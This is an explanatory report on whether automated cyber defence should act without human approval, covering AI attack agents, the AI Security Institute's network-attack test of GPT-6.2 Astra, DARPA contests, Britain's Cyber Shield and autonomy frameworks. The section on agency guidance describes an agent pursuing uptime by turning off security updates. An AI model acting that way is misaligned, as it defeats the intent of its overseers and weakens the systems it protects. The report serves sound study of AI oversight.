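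Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks team that investigates break-ins for victims, found that the fastest attackers in its cases took 72 minutes to go from first access to stealing data. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, measured how long groups that break in take to pass their access to another group. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which Mandiant attributes partly to the first group installing its partners' tools before the handover.

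AI agents can work faster still. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, told Columbus that an agent issues about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person at a keyboard. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent changed its approach 29 seconds after the network blocked its first attempt, and had stolen credentials 17 minutes later. In July 2026 Amazon watched an agent complete an attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

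It is less clear how common such attacks are. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 in 30 days, which isn't many for a company with customers worldwide. CrowdStrike could study four of the attackers closely because they had left their tools in open directories, so it may know most about careless attackers. Rapid7, another vendor, found that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) also plays down the effect of AI on practical defence.

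The argument from speed holds even without AI attackers, though. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, described the 27-second breakout as "human speed with better tools". If people with good tools can be that fast, defenders already have a problem, and AI agents would make such fast attacks more common.

### Where the time goes

A defender keeps an intruder on the first computer only if

time to detect + wait for approval + time to act < breakout time

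Suppose detection takes 19 minutes and isolating a computer takes one. If an intruder has the average breakout time of 29 minutes, the person who approves the action has nine minutes to see the request, understand it and decide. A team on duty can do that, but an administrator who is asleep cannot. Microsoft's approval setting holds a proposed action for up to seven days, which suits much slower attacks.

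On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and AI agents then carried out the rest of the attack. The institute reported that it detected the attack in 19 minutes on average, took 19 hours to first respond and needed another nine hours to contain the attack. If these periods followed one another, detection took about 1% of the total time.

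This is unusually good evidence for automatic responses, because a victim with nothing to sell published it. It is also an extreme case, because the volunteers had to gather in person and spent part of the 19 hours working out a plan. A company with analysts on duty around the clock would have responded faster, even without automation.

Automatic action removes the wait for approval but does not speed up detection. The agent that attacked Amazon's decoy finished in less than 13 minutes, so a defence that took 19 minutes to detect it would have been too late even if it then acted instantly.

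### More work than staff

Alerts can also arrive faster than people can review them. A hypothetical team of five analysts, each handling six alerts an hour, can review 30 an hour. If 36 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by six an hour. After about two and a half hours, a new alert waits more than 29 minutes for review, and by the end of an eight-hour shift it waits more than an hour and a half. Any team that keeps receiving more alerts than it can handle will fall further behind unless it hires more people, ignores some alerts or lets software deal with some of them.

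Automatic sorting would shorten the queue without allowing software to isolate anything. The volume of alerts is therefore a stronger argument for automation in general than for acting without approval. It supports acting without approval only where people still cannot review the remaining alerts in time after sorting.

Software flaws present a similar problem, because developers have to write a repair for each one and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes large technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project fixing more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). Horne credits AI with speeding up both the discovery and the repair of flaws. But organisations that test updates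 by hand before installing them now have much more testing to do. Rapid7 found that attackers exploit severe flaws within three days on average, so an organisation that installs updates once a month would often install them after attacks had begun.

Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation when Horne spoke in November 2026. Attackers may need time to catch up, or most of the newly discovered flaws may be of little use to them. Either way, the number of flaws overstates the immediate danger, though it does measure how much work defenders have.

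### The AI Security Institute's test

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test that suggests an attack may soon cost little. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how AI models attacked a simulated company network that had strong security controls. AISI had planted a way in for the models to find in earlier tests, but not in this one. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the company's research section without human help.

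| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. As well as running existing tools, the models tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

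*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that helped the attacker. Antivirus-type protection ran automatically on the computers, but there was no security team, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have broken into those computers. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they didn't work well in the simulation.

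Other differences from a real company could have helped or hindered the models. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. Cloud security tools might have stopped the models, but a forgotten server or a careless employee might have given them an easier route. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do. It expected that the models could do better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide.

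The biggest gap is the absence of defenders, because the models were slow. The median run took 15.4 hours, more than thirty times CrowdStrike's average breakout time, which would give a watchful team most of a day to notice something. If monitoring had a 10% chance of catching the attack each hour, the chance of it staying hidden for t hours would be 0.9^t, or about 20% for the median run and 57% for the fastest. Nobody has measured the real hourly chance for these models. It could be high, since they ran many experiments against the network, or low if they learned to avoid detection.

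So the test is strong evidence about the cost of an attack but weak evidence about its speed. At $168 a run, an attacker could afford to try hundreds of organisations at once, and each would need a person or an automated system ready to respond. The result doesn't show, however, that defences have to respond without human approval.

### What automated defenders have done in contests

The US defence research agency, DARPA, has run two contests for automated defence. In its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and exploit the flaws in its opponents' copies. DARPA simplified the task by using programs written for a stripped-down operating system. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and came last.

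Mayhem's defeat is now weak evidence about what machines can do, because it predates the language models that current systems use. It still shows that a machine that wins a contest against other machines may be worse than people.

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws that DARPA had planted. The systems combined language models with older tools for analysing programs. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%), compared with 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. They patched 43, or about 80% of the planted flaws they found. DARPA announced this as 68% of the flaws identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 flaws that DARPA hadn't planted.

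The 2025 contest showed that machines can do much of the work of finding and fixing flaws. Unlike the 2016 contest, it had no opponent who reacted to the repairs, and it didn't test whether machines can recognise an intruder and decide how to respond.

### Why a patch is easier to check

A system that repairs software can check its own work in three steps:

- Run an input that triggers the flaw and confirm that the original program fails.
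- Apply the patch, rebuild the program and confirm that the same input no longer causes the failure.
- Run the program's ordinary tests to see whether everything else still works.

The system can do all this on a copy, as many times as needed, before anyone uses the new version. The first step also avoids much of the base-rate problem, because an input that crashes the program proves the program has a flaw, however rare such flaws are.

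A response to an intrusion has no equivalent test. Suppose an administrator's account logs in at 3 a.m. from a new address and copies a large database. This could be a thief or an administrator making an emergency backup from a hotel. The system can't repeat the event to find out, and an attacker may have tried to make the evidence look ordinary. If the system blocks the account and the copying stops, that doesn't show who was using it, since blocking would have stopped either one.

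A bad patch can still pass the tests. It may block the one input the system tried but leave a slightly different one working, or break a feature the ordinary tests don't cover. If a system writes 1,000 patches, 200 of them bad, and tests catch 90% of the bad ones, 20 bad patches will pass along with the 800 good ones. An organisation can reduce the risk by installing a patch on a few computers first. It has time for this if nobody is exploiting the flaw yet, but not when it needs to isolate an intruder.

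The success of automated patching is therefore a good argument for more automated patching, but it is much weaker evidence about whether software should isolate computers or block accounts without waiting for approval.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

In July 2026 the NCSC, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, set out plans for Cyber Shield, a system to protect government networks and critical services. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, red AI agents would probe systems for weaknesses and blue agents would defend them in real time.

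The organisations that own the networks would keep control of the agents. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* adds that the agents would share what they learn across organisations, detect and contain breaches, and start by identifying weaknesses and later repair them automatically. This order makes sense because a wrong repair may stop a service, which is worse than the time wasted on a wrong report.

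The plan has six functions at very different stages of development. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC acknowledges that some functions will need significant research progress. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the aim is to have the system running within five years, but the NCSC gave no timeline in its July plan.

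*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He considered ideas for autonomous defence too immature to rely on. That doesn't contradict the plan, which is for research and testing, but it counts against any organisation handing over control now. Computer Weekly similarly reported that Cyber Shield could spread better defences across the country but faces considerable challenges.

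As with any widely shared detector, one evasion can also work against every organisation using a national system. Agents could help the other organisations react by sharing information, but only if that information was correct.

The NCSC also gives reasons to do simpler things first. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and established good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may not be. An organisation that closes the easy routes in has fewer intrusions to contain, and so less need for an instant response. Prevention won't stop every intruder, however, and the organisation must still deal with those who get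 through.

### What automatic containment has achieved

Measured results from real networks are limited, and the main ones come from companies that sell the products. ReliaQuest claims that AI helps responders contain attacks quickly. Microsoft was more specific, reporting in its 2024 Digital Defense Report that the share of ransomware attacks that got as far as encrypting the victim's files had fallen threefold over two years. It partly credited automatic attack disruption, a feature that isolates compromised computers and accounts without waiting for approval.

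Microsoft's comparison of earlier and later attacks can't show how much of the threefold fall came from automatic action, because much else changed in those two years. Customers may have improved their passwords and backups, and some criminals moved from encrypting data to only stealing it. The comparison also doesn't count how often the feature isolated a harmless computer or account.

Microsoft also found that in more than 90% of the attacks that reached the ransom stage, the attackers had used a device that the organisation didn't manage. Defensive software has less control over computers where it isn't installed, so for many organisations, bringing forgotten computers under management may do as much good as removing the approval step on the others.

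A vendor could measure the effect of automatic containment much better by randomly choosing which customers get it first. If 1,000 customers have agreed to switch it on, 500 chosen at random could start now and the rest three months later. The vendor could then compare how many computers intruders reached in each group, how much data they took and how many harmless computers the software isolated. Serious intrusions are rare in any one company, so a small trial might be inconclusive, but the largest vendors have enough customers to run a big one.

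## The case for human approval of defensive actions

People who want a person to approve defensive actions mostly accept that attackers are fast. They argue that a defender's mistake can do as much harm as an attack, and that attackers don't face the same problem.

### Why defenders can't work like attackers

In the NCSC's September 2026 article *One does not simply defend agentically*, agency official Dave Chismon explained why he considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on. The article opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems and defenders face political ones. Defenders' problems are political because they have to change systems that other people depend on and will complain about, whereas an attacker needs to know whether an exploit works.

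Martin reports from the article that an attacker also gets a clear signal of success, such as the exploit working or the malware contacting its owner. Automated tools do well with such signals because they can try something, check the result and try again. Defensive work often has no clear end state for a tool to check. A defender's failed action can also disrupt the live systems it was meant to protect, whereas an attacker's failed attempt may have no further effect. Chismon's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN staff use to connect from outside, and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working.

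Suppose an AI agent makes the right move 95% of the time. An attacker who uses it 20 times can expect one failed attempt, and can try again. A defender who lets it take 20 actions on a working network can expect one mistake, which may cause an outage.

The contrast is sharpest for criminals who attack many organisations and don't care what happens to any of them. Spies have to be more careful, because crashing a server may expose them, and so do the testers whom companies hire to attack their own networks. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that these testers' biggest worry about automated attacks, named by 52% of respondents, is real damage to working systems.

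Testing actions on a copy first, as automated patching does, can catch some of these mistakes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cloud networks that tries repairs on a replica and applies only the verified steps to the real network. Such a test could show that a firewall rule stops the payroll software, but not whether the alert behind the rule was real.

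### Two failures that needed no attacker

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus. On many computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the antivirus program removed the file, and the computers lost their network connection or kept restarting. The University of Michigan's hospitals and medical school reported trouble on 8,000 of their 25,000 computers. McAfee estimated that the fault affected less than half a percent of its business customers.

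McAfee replaced the update the same day, but computers without a network connection couldn't download the replacement, so staff had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8,000 repairs would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

The mistake came from a signature rather than machine learning, but it was still a false positive followed by an automatic response. McAfee's testers hadn't tried the update on that combination of Windows and antivirus versions. A request for approval might well have prevented the damage, because an administrator would probably have hesitated to remove a Windows system file from thousands of computers at once. The middle setting in Microsoft's product would have required approval because the file was in the Windows directory.

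The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was much larger, though a faulty update caused it, not an AI decision or a response to a supposed attack. CrowdStrike had sent its Windows customers a file with new detection rules. The rules expected 21 input values but the program supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory outside its limits and crashed Windows. A bug in an automated check had let the file through.

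Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on startup before they could download the correction. Staff had to start these computers in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

Human approval of defensive actions wouldn't have prevented this outage, because there was no such action to approve. Sending the file to a few customers first probably would have prevented it, and CrowdStrike adopted staged releases afterwards. The outage supports Chismon's argument in a more limited way, because defensive software has such deep access to the computers it protects that one mistake can stop all of them at once. Both failures also show a weakness of rollback, since the mistake cut the computers off from the repair.

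These are two of the worst failures in the industry's history, so they don't show how often automatic actions go wrong. Antivirus programs quarantine files every day without asking for approval, and most of their mistakes inconvenience only a few people.

### What the security agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It also advises them to consider first whether they could drop the task or automate it more simply. If they do use an agent, it recommends giving the agent limited access at first, adding more as they learn how it behaves, and taking access away after failures.

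The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action, and to review those where an error would do a lot of damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When the agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask.

One argument for human approval is that an agent can meet its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them, so people may not notice the mistake until later.

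The agencies wrote this guidance for AI agents in general, including ones that approve purchases or answer customers. For many of these agents, waiting an hour for a person's approval does little harm. The main objection to requiring approval in cyber defence is what an intruder could do in that hour, and the agencies don't take this into account. The intruder can continue, too, when the agent stops because it is uncertain. The guidance is also hard to apply to isolating a computer, which is usually easy to undo but has a high impact if the computer runs something important.

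The NCSC gave further advice on agents in August 2026. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. CIR Magazine adds that organisations should be able to shut an agent down quickly and trace each action to a particular system or user.

These are not objections in principle. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Chismon thinks the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to use is still unsolved, and the NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on it as part of Cyber Shield.

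### How much autonomy defenders allow now

Researchers who build defensive agents usually keep a person in control. Shahriar and colleagues sorted 82 systems from the research literature by how much each does without human approval.

| What the system does | Offensive systems (47) | Defensive systems (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Only recommends | 0 | 5 |
| Assists a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| Does parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
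| Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

83% of the offensive systems run from start to finish by themselves, but only 14% of the defensive ones do. Even fewer may take action on a network, because the example Shahriar and colleagues give works on threat intelligence. They found only six papers on responding to attacks, compared with 27 on detecting them.

Shahriar and colleagues attribute defensive agents' lower autonomy to deliberate caution rather than a lack of ability, since isolating a computer by mistake can disrupt an organisation. But their counts don't rule out limited ability as a cause. Many offensive systems run in a sandbox, where mistakes harm nobody, and they also note that both offensive and defensive work clusters around tasks with immediate feedback. Defensive agents may be less autonomous partly because their developers can't easily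 tell when the agents are right.

Surveys of security staff also find little full autonomy. In July 2026 Bromiley reported the answers of 536 people whose organisations used AI or planned to. Of those who already used it for security, 7% (only about 30 people) described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. Bromiley wrote the report for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, but a security vendor sponsored it and Bromiley works for another.

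About two-thirds of the same respondents said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than 20 times. When asked which decisions they trusted AI to make without a person, 37% chose incident response and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. The second figure matters more, because a good response depends on first judging correctly whether there is a threat.

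Only 17% formally tracked their AI's false positive rate, and 25% tracked the share of real threats it caught. An organisation that measures neither can't tell whether it needs the approval step.

Darktrace, which sells automated defence, found somewhat more autonomy in its 2026 survey. Among security professionals, 14% let AI take some remedial actions independently, 70% let it act with human approval and 13% let it only recommend actions. The wording probably explains some of the gap between 14% and 7%, because a team that lets AI take "some" actions independently may still watch it closely.

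Darktrace also found that 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its output better. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Perhaps most of them are waiting for something other than a better explanation, and would learn more from a record of how often the system had been right.

Estimates of how many security teams use AI at all vary much more:

- Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.
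- Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) puts deployment at 40%, with another 56% evaluating or piloting it.
- Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports research by the security company Flashpoint in which only 25% of teams had actively deployed AI.

"Use" can mean that one analyst pastes logs into a chatbot, while "deployed" suggests that the organisation decided to adopt the tool. Most respondents probably did not think of the antivirus program that has quarantined files on their computers for years. The surveys therefore show reluctance to let AI take new kinds of action, but they understate how much defensive software already does by itself.

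### Who answers for a mistake

Chismon also argues that a person must weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because a mistake can do so much damage and success is so hard to measure. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's IT, except that they could phone the defenders to complain.

Software can't take responsibility in this sense, because nobody can discipline it and it has nothing to lose. The joint guidance also warns that if one agent gathers evidence, another plans a response and a third carries it out, the organisation may be unable to tell which of them caused an error. Their logs may be incomplete, or so long and repetitive that nobody can find the relevant part. If a named person approved the action, investigators can at least start with that person.

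But somebody can be responsible for an automatic action without approving it individually. According to the NCSC's own summary of the joint guidance, which New Business republished, people are accountable for deciding to deploy an agent, the access they gave it, the safeguards around it and the consequences. The summary also recommends that, before connecting an agent to real systems, the organisation settle who owns it, who monitors it and who can stop it. A manager who authorises software to isolate office laptops, but not servers, could meet all these conditions without approving each isolation. This standard is less demanding than Chismon's and is compatible with an action envelope.

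Requiring approval can also put responsibility on the wrong person. An analyst on the night shift may have two minutes to decide whether to isolate a server they have never heard of. If they isolate it wrongly, everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas if they wait and the intruder spreads, people will mostly blame the intruder. Chismon's remark about the board describes this incentive well, but it also gives us reason to expect analysts to wait too long. The NCSC recognises part of the problem in its summary, and asks organisations to empower people to intervene and give them a reason to do so.

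### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it does little to settle the dispute. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware that users tend to rely on such systems too much.

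The Act doesn't generally require human approval of each action. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a person on the loop with a working stop button could be enough, depending on the risk.

Under the original Act, the rule would apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone that to 2 December 2027. The date makes little difference to most cyber defence. The list includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components, so the rule normally wouldn't cover a program that only detects intruders at a power company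 and isolates affected computers.

A recital guides how a law is interpreted but isn't itself binding. A product can also be high-risk for another reason. For example, an intrusion detector could fall under the Act's rules on employment if an employer also used it to evaluate how staff behave at work.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, is more relevant to the accountability argument. It requires the management of organisations in important sectors to approve their cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and managers can be liable for failures. This makes people responsible for the system as a whole without requiring them to approve each action.

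### What waiting for approval costs

The main objection to requiring approval is that waiting can also do harm. Suppose a company's software asks to isolate 100 office laptops, and 58 of the requests are about real intruders, which is the precision in the best case of Axelsson's example. If the software acts at once, it disconnects 42 employees by mistake. They lose up to 42 hours of work in total if the IT staff reconnect each laptop within an hour. Waiting half an hour for each approval may save most of those hours, but it gives each of the 58 intruders another half hour, about as long as the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data needs to reach a second computer.

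For ordinary laptops, acting at once looks clearly better, but that could change if just one of the 42 mistakes took a hospital's patient records offline. Defenders of human approval are concerned about mistakes like that, while their critics are usually thinking of laptops.

Approval can take minutes instead of half an hour if an organisation always keeps someone on duty to respond. But a week has 168 hours, so covering one position around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Large companies can afford that or hire an outside firm to do it. A school or a small clinic often can't, so if a person there must approve every defensive action, none will be taken at night.

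Many teams are already too busy. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of security operations teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts, and reports that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. Requests to isolate a computer would presumably get priority, so fewer than half would go unanswered, but when one does, the computer stays connected, just as it would if the request were refused.

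Some people doubt that speed is a new problem that calls for AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points to WannaCry, ransomware that spread between networks by itself in 2017 and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them, because Marcus Hutchins, the researcher behind the MalwareTech blog, had activated its kill switch.

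WannaCry shows the value of prevention, but it is a poor argument for human approval. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months earlier, and computers that had it were safe from that route of infection. An organisation without the patch had no time to consider infected computers one at a time. It needed to cut those computers off automatically, which a simple rule could have done without AI.

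## The case for setting autonomy action by action

The two sides in the dispute over human approval can both be right if one is thinking of office laptops and the other of servers that a whole business depends on. A middle position holds that an organisation should decide which actions its software may take alone, and needn't settle whether defence in general should be automatic.

*Self-Healing by design* (2026), a paper on systems that recover from attacks by themselves, instead gives a whole system one autonomy level of low, medium or high. But its medium level allows some changes without approval and requires approval for others, so someone still has to decide for each action whether it needs approval.

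A single autonomy level also hides the difference between what a system can work out and what it may change. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run IT services, points out that letting an agent choose its own diagnostic queries makes it more capable but doesn't authorise it to change anything. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a similar criticism that an earlier scheme didn't clearly distinguish between an agent that may make changes with approval and one that can only read but does so unsupervised.

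### Ghanem's levels and criteria

Ghanem's five-level framework, from July 2026, is the most detailed version of the position that autonomy should be set action by action. It covers software that builds and tests programs as well as software that defends networks.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
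| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares the action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action (in the loop) |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts within an action envelope | Set the envelope, watch, stop the software if necessary and check a sample afterwards (on the loop) |
| L4, full autonomy | Acts | Learn of it afterwards, if at all (out of the loop) |

Ghanem thinks most disputes about human oversight are about whether it means L2 or L3. At L2, a person decides on each action as it comes up, while at L3 they decide in advance on a whole class of actions.

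Ghanem answers the argument from speed with the action envelope. The software acts immediately inside the envelope but has to wait for approval to act outside it. If an action outside the envelope can't wait, the software is not allowed to take it. A named owner sets policy on the envelopes and answers for the results at every level, including L4. This meets part of Chismon's demand that a person answer for each defensive action, though not the demand that a person weigh each one.

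Five properties of an action determine the highest level it may have:

- Consequence: how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- Reversibility: whether someone can undo it, and how quickly.
- Time-criticality: whether the decision has to come sooner than a competent person could review it.
- Verifiability: whether there is a way to check the action that doesn't depend on the model proposing it.
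- Adversarial exposure: whether an attacker can influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes part of the defence itself, such as a detector's threshold.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important factor, because a mistake that someone can undo only takes time and money to fix. The rule for assigning autonomy levels is roughly as follows.

| Highest level allowed | Conditions |
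|---|---|
| L4 | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a good independent check and low adversarial exposure |
| L3 | Too urgent for human review, and either easy to undo or easy to check; or all the L4 conditions except one |
| L2 | High consequence or hard to undo, with enough time for an informed review |
| L1 | Hard to check, with high consequence or high adversarial exposure |
| Always a human decision | Changing an envelope or the system's requirements, accepting remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, switching off a control, signing off an incident |

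An action can fit more than one row of the table. Isolating a suspicious server is urgent and may be easy to undo, which allows L3. But usually no independent check can confirm that the intruder is real, and the consequences are high, which points to L1. Ghanem's examples put this action at L3, so presumably the highest row that fits applies. An organisation that applied the lowest row instead would keep nearly every response to an intrusion at L1, because attackers can influence the evidence for all of them.

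The rule also lets software take an urgent action that is easy to check but impossible to undo. That conflicts with Ghanem's description of the envelope, which includes only actions the organisation can reverse in a tolerable time. The stricter limit seems safer for cyber defence, where independent checks are scarce.

### Four defensive actions

Ghanem would let software rank alerts with L4 autonomy, because ranking changes nothing on the network. But a team that receives more alerts than it can review may never reach the lowest-ranked ones, so ranking an alert low has the same effect as dismissing it. An attacker who knows what makes alerts rank low can exploit this. For an overloaded team, ranking therefore fails at least the L4 condition on adversarial exposure, which would leave it at L3, with someone checking a sample of the low-ranked alerts.

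Blocking a network address is an L3 action if the block expires automatically. Suppose the software may block an address for 30 minutes and have at most 50 blocked at once. Even if every block is a mistake, no more than 50 addresses lose access at a time, and each regains it within half an hour even if nobody notices the error. The envelope would also need to limit repeated blocks, since the software could otherwise keep renewing the same mistake. It would also need to list addresses the software may never block, in case an attacker triggers blocks on purpose.

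Isolating a production computer, one that runs live services, is L3 only if the organisation has a tested, automatic way to restore it. Otherwise it is L2. Testing matters because an isolated computer may not be able to receive the command to reconnect, much as the computers in the McAfee and CrowdStrike failures couldn't download their repairs. Reconnecting a shop's server also doesn't recover the orders it missed, so the envelope needs a time limit too.

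Retraining a detector on newly collected data always needs the owner's decision, and a person must then approve the update itself at L2. Ghanem also wants an independent party to test the new version on data held back from training, and wants planted examples that would reveal poisoning. These safeguards are needed because attackers can supply some of the data. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021) gives the example of an antivirus vendor that keeps updating its model with data from many customers. Activity on one customer's network can then change how well the product protects an unrelated government network.

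This caution has a drawback, because frequent retraining also shortens the time an evasion keeps working. Weekly retraining would need 52 sign-offs a year, which an owner could take seriously. Daily retraining would need 365, most of which would probably become a formality. Ghanem's rule therefore suits detectors with occasional releases better than ones that learn continuously.

### Writing the limits down

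An envelope has to be specific enough for software to follow. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows a method from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only on certain roads and in certain conditions. It defines the envelope for cyber defence as the allowed combinations of asset, time, data sensitivity and response. Its example for a company looks roughly like this:

| | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
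|---|---|---|
| Asset | Computers that don't run live services; test accounts | Live administrative roles; services that customers use |
| Time | Normal supervised operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal or low-sensitivity | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Response | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

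The software can also be given more autonomy in an emergency. For example, it might be temporarily allowed to isolate a live server if there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the reporting systems are trustworthy.

To illustrate their audit method, Kang and colleagues invented a case in which this would go wrong. A defensive agent sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does, and isolates it. The files are being renamed because staff are carrying out an approved migration, and isolating the server takes down a service that customers use. The logs are complete, a person could have intervened in time and the rollback works. The mistake was that nobody had entered the migration in the envelope. Because the case is invented, it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that keeping an envelope up to date is continuing work, since staff have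 to report every unusual job before it starts.

### Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix

In *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (August 2026), Zeltser treats the same question as a matter of record-keeping. Zeltser cites Bromiley's SANS survey, in which only 41% of organisations said they used generative AI for security under a strict policy, while another 39% used it informally with no policy. A team that keeps no record of what its AI may do has to work it out from tool settings and the memory of whoever chose them.

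The matrix has one row for each workflow, such as isolating computers after a detection. Each row lists how independently the AI may act, who is accountable for its actions, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, and when the permission expires or needs review.

Zeltser also has five levels, L0 to L4, adapted from the levels for self-driving cars, and they correspond closely to Ghanem's. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser calls the step from L2 to L3 the biggest jump in authority, which is also where Ghanem draws the critical line. The main difference is that Ghanem judges each action by five criteria, while Zeltser sorts actions into five classes (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class its own level in each workflow. The level depends mainly on how much damage a wrong action could do and whether someone can undo it before the damage spreads.

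An action counts as a write if the AI can undo it by itself, and as a delete if it can't. Isolating a computer is a write because the AI can reconnect it in the same product. Killing a program is a delete because the contents of its memory can't be recovered, and they may be the only evidence of what an attacker did. Quarantining a file is also a delete, even though an administrator can usually restore it, because restoring it relies on a saved copy. Zeltser doesn't let a safeguard change an action's class, because a team could then relabel a dangerous action as safe by adding a backup, and the label would be wrong if the backup failed.

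Zeltser is more cautious than Ghanem about isolating computers. In the sample matrix, whose values are invented, an analyst approves each isolation at first (L2). If the isolations are accurate for a quarter, the AI may then isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval when detection confidence is high (L3). An analyst must still approve isolating servers or any further workstations. Two false isolations in a quarter are a reason to return to L2. Ghanem's rule would allow L3 from the start if the rollback works, whereas Zeltser wants a record of accurate isolations first.

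A quarter without errors may be weak evidence that an AI is reliable. If the AI isolated 20 computers and was right every time, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a system with that error rate would get 20 in a row right about once in 20 attempts. After 300 correct isolations, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Few organisations isolate 300 computers in a quarter, so small ones would do better to wait for a set number of cases rather than a set date, or to rely on pooled figures from a vendor.

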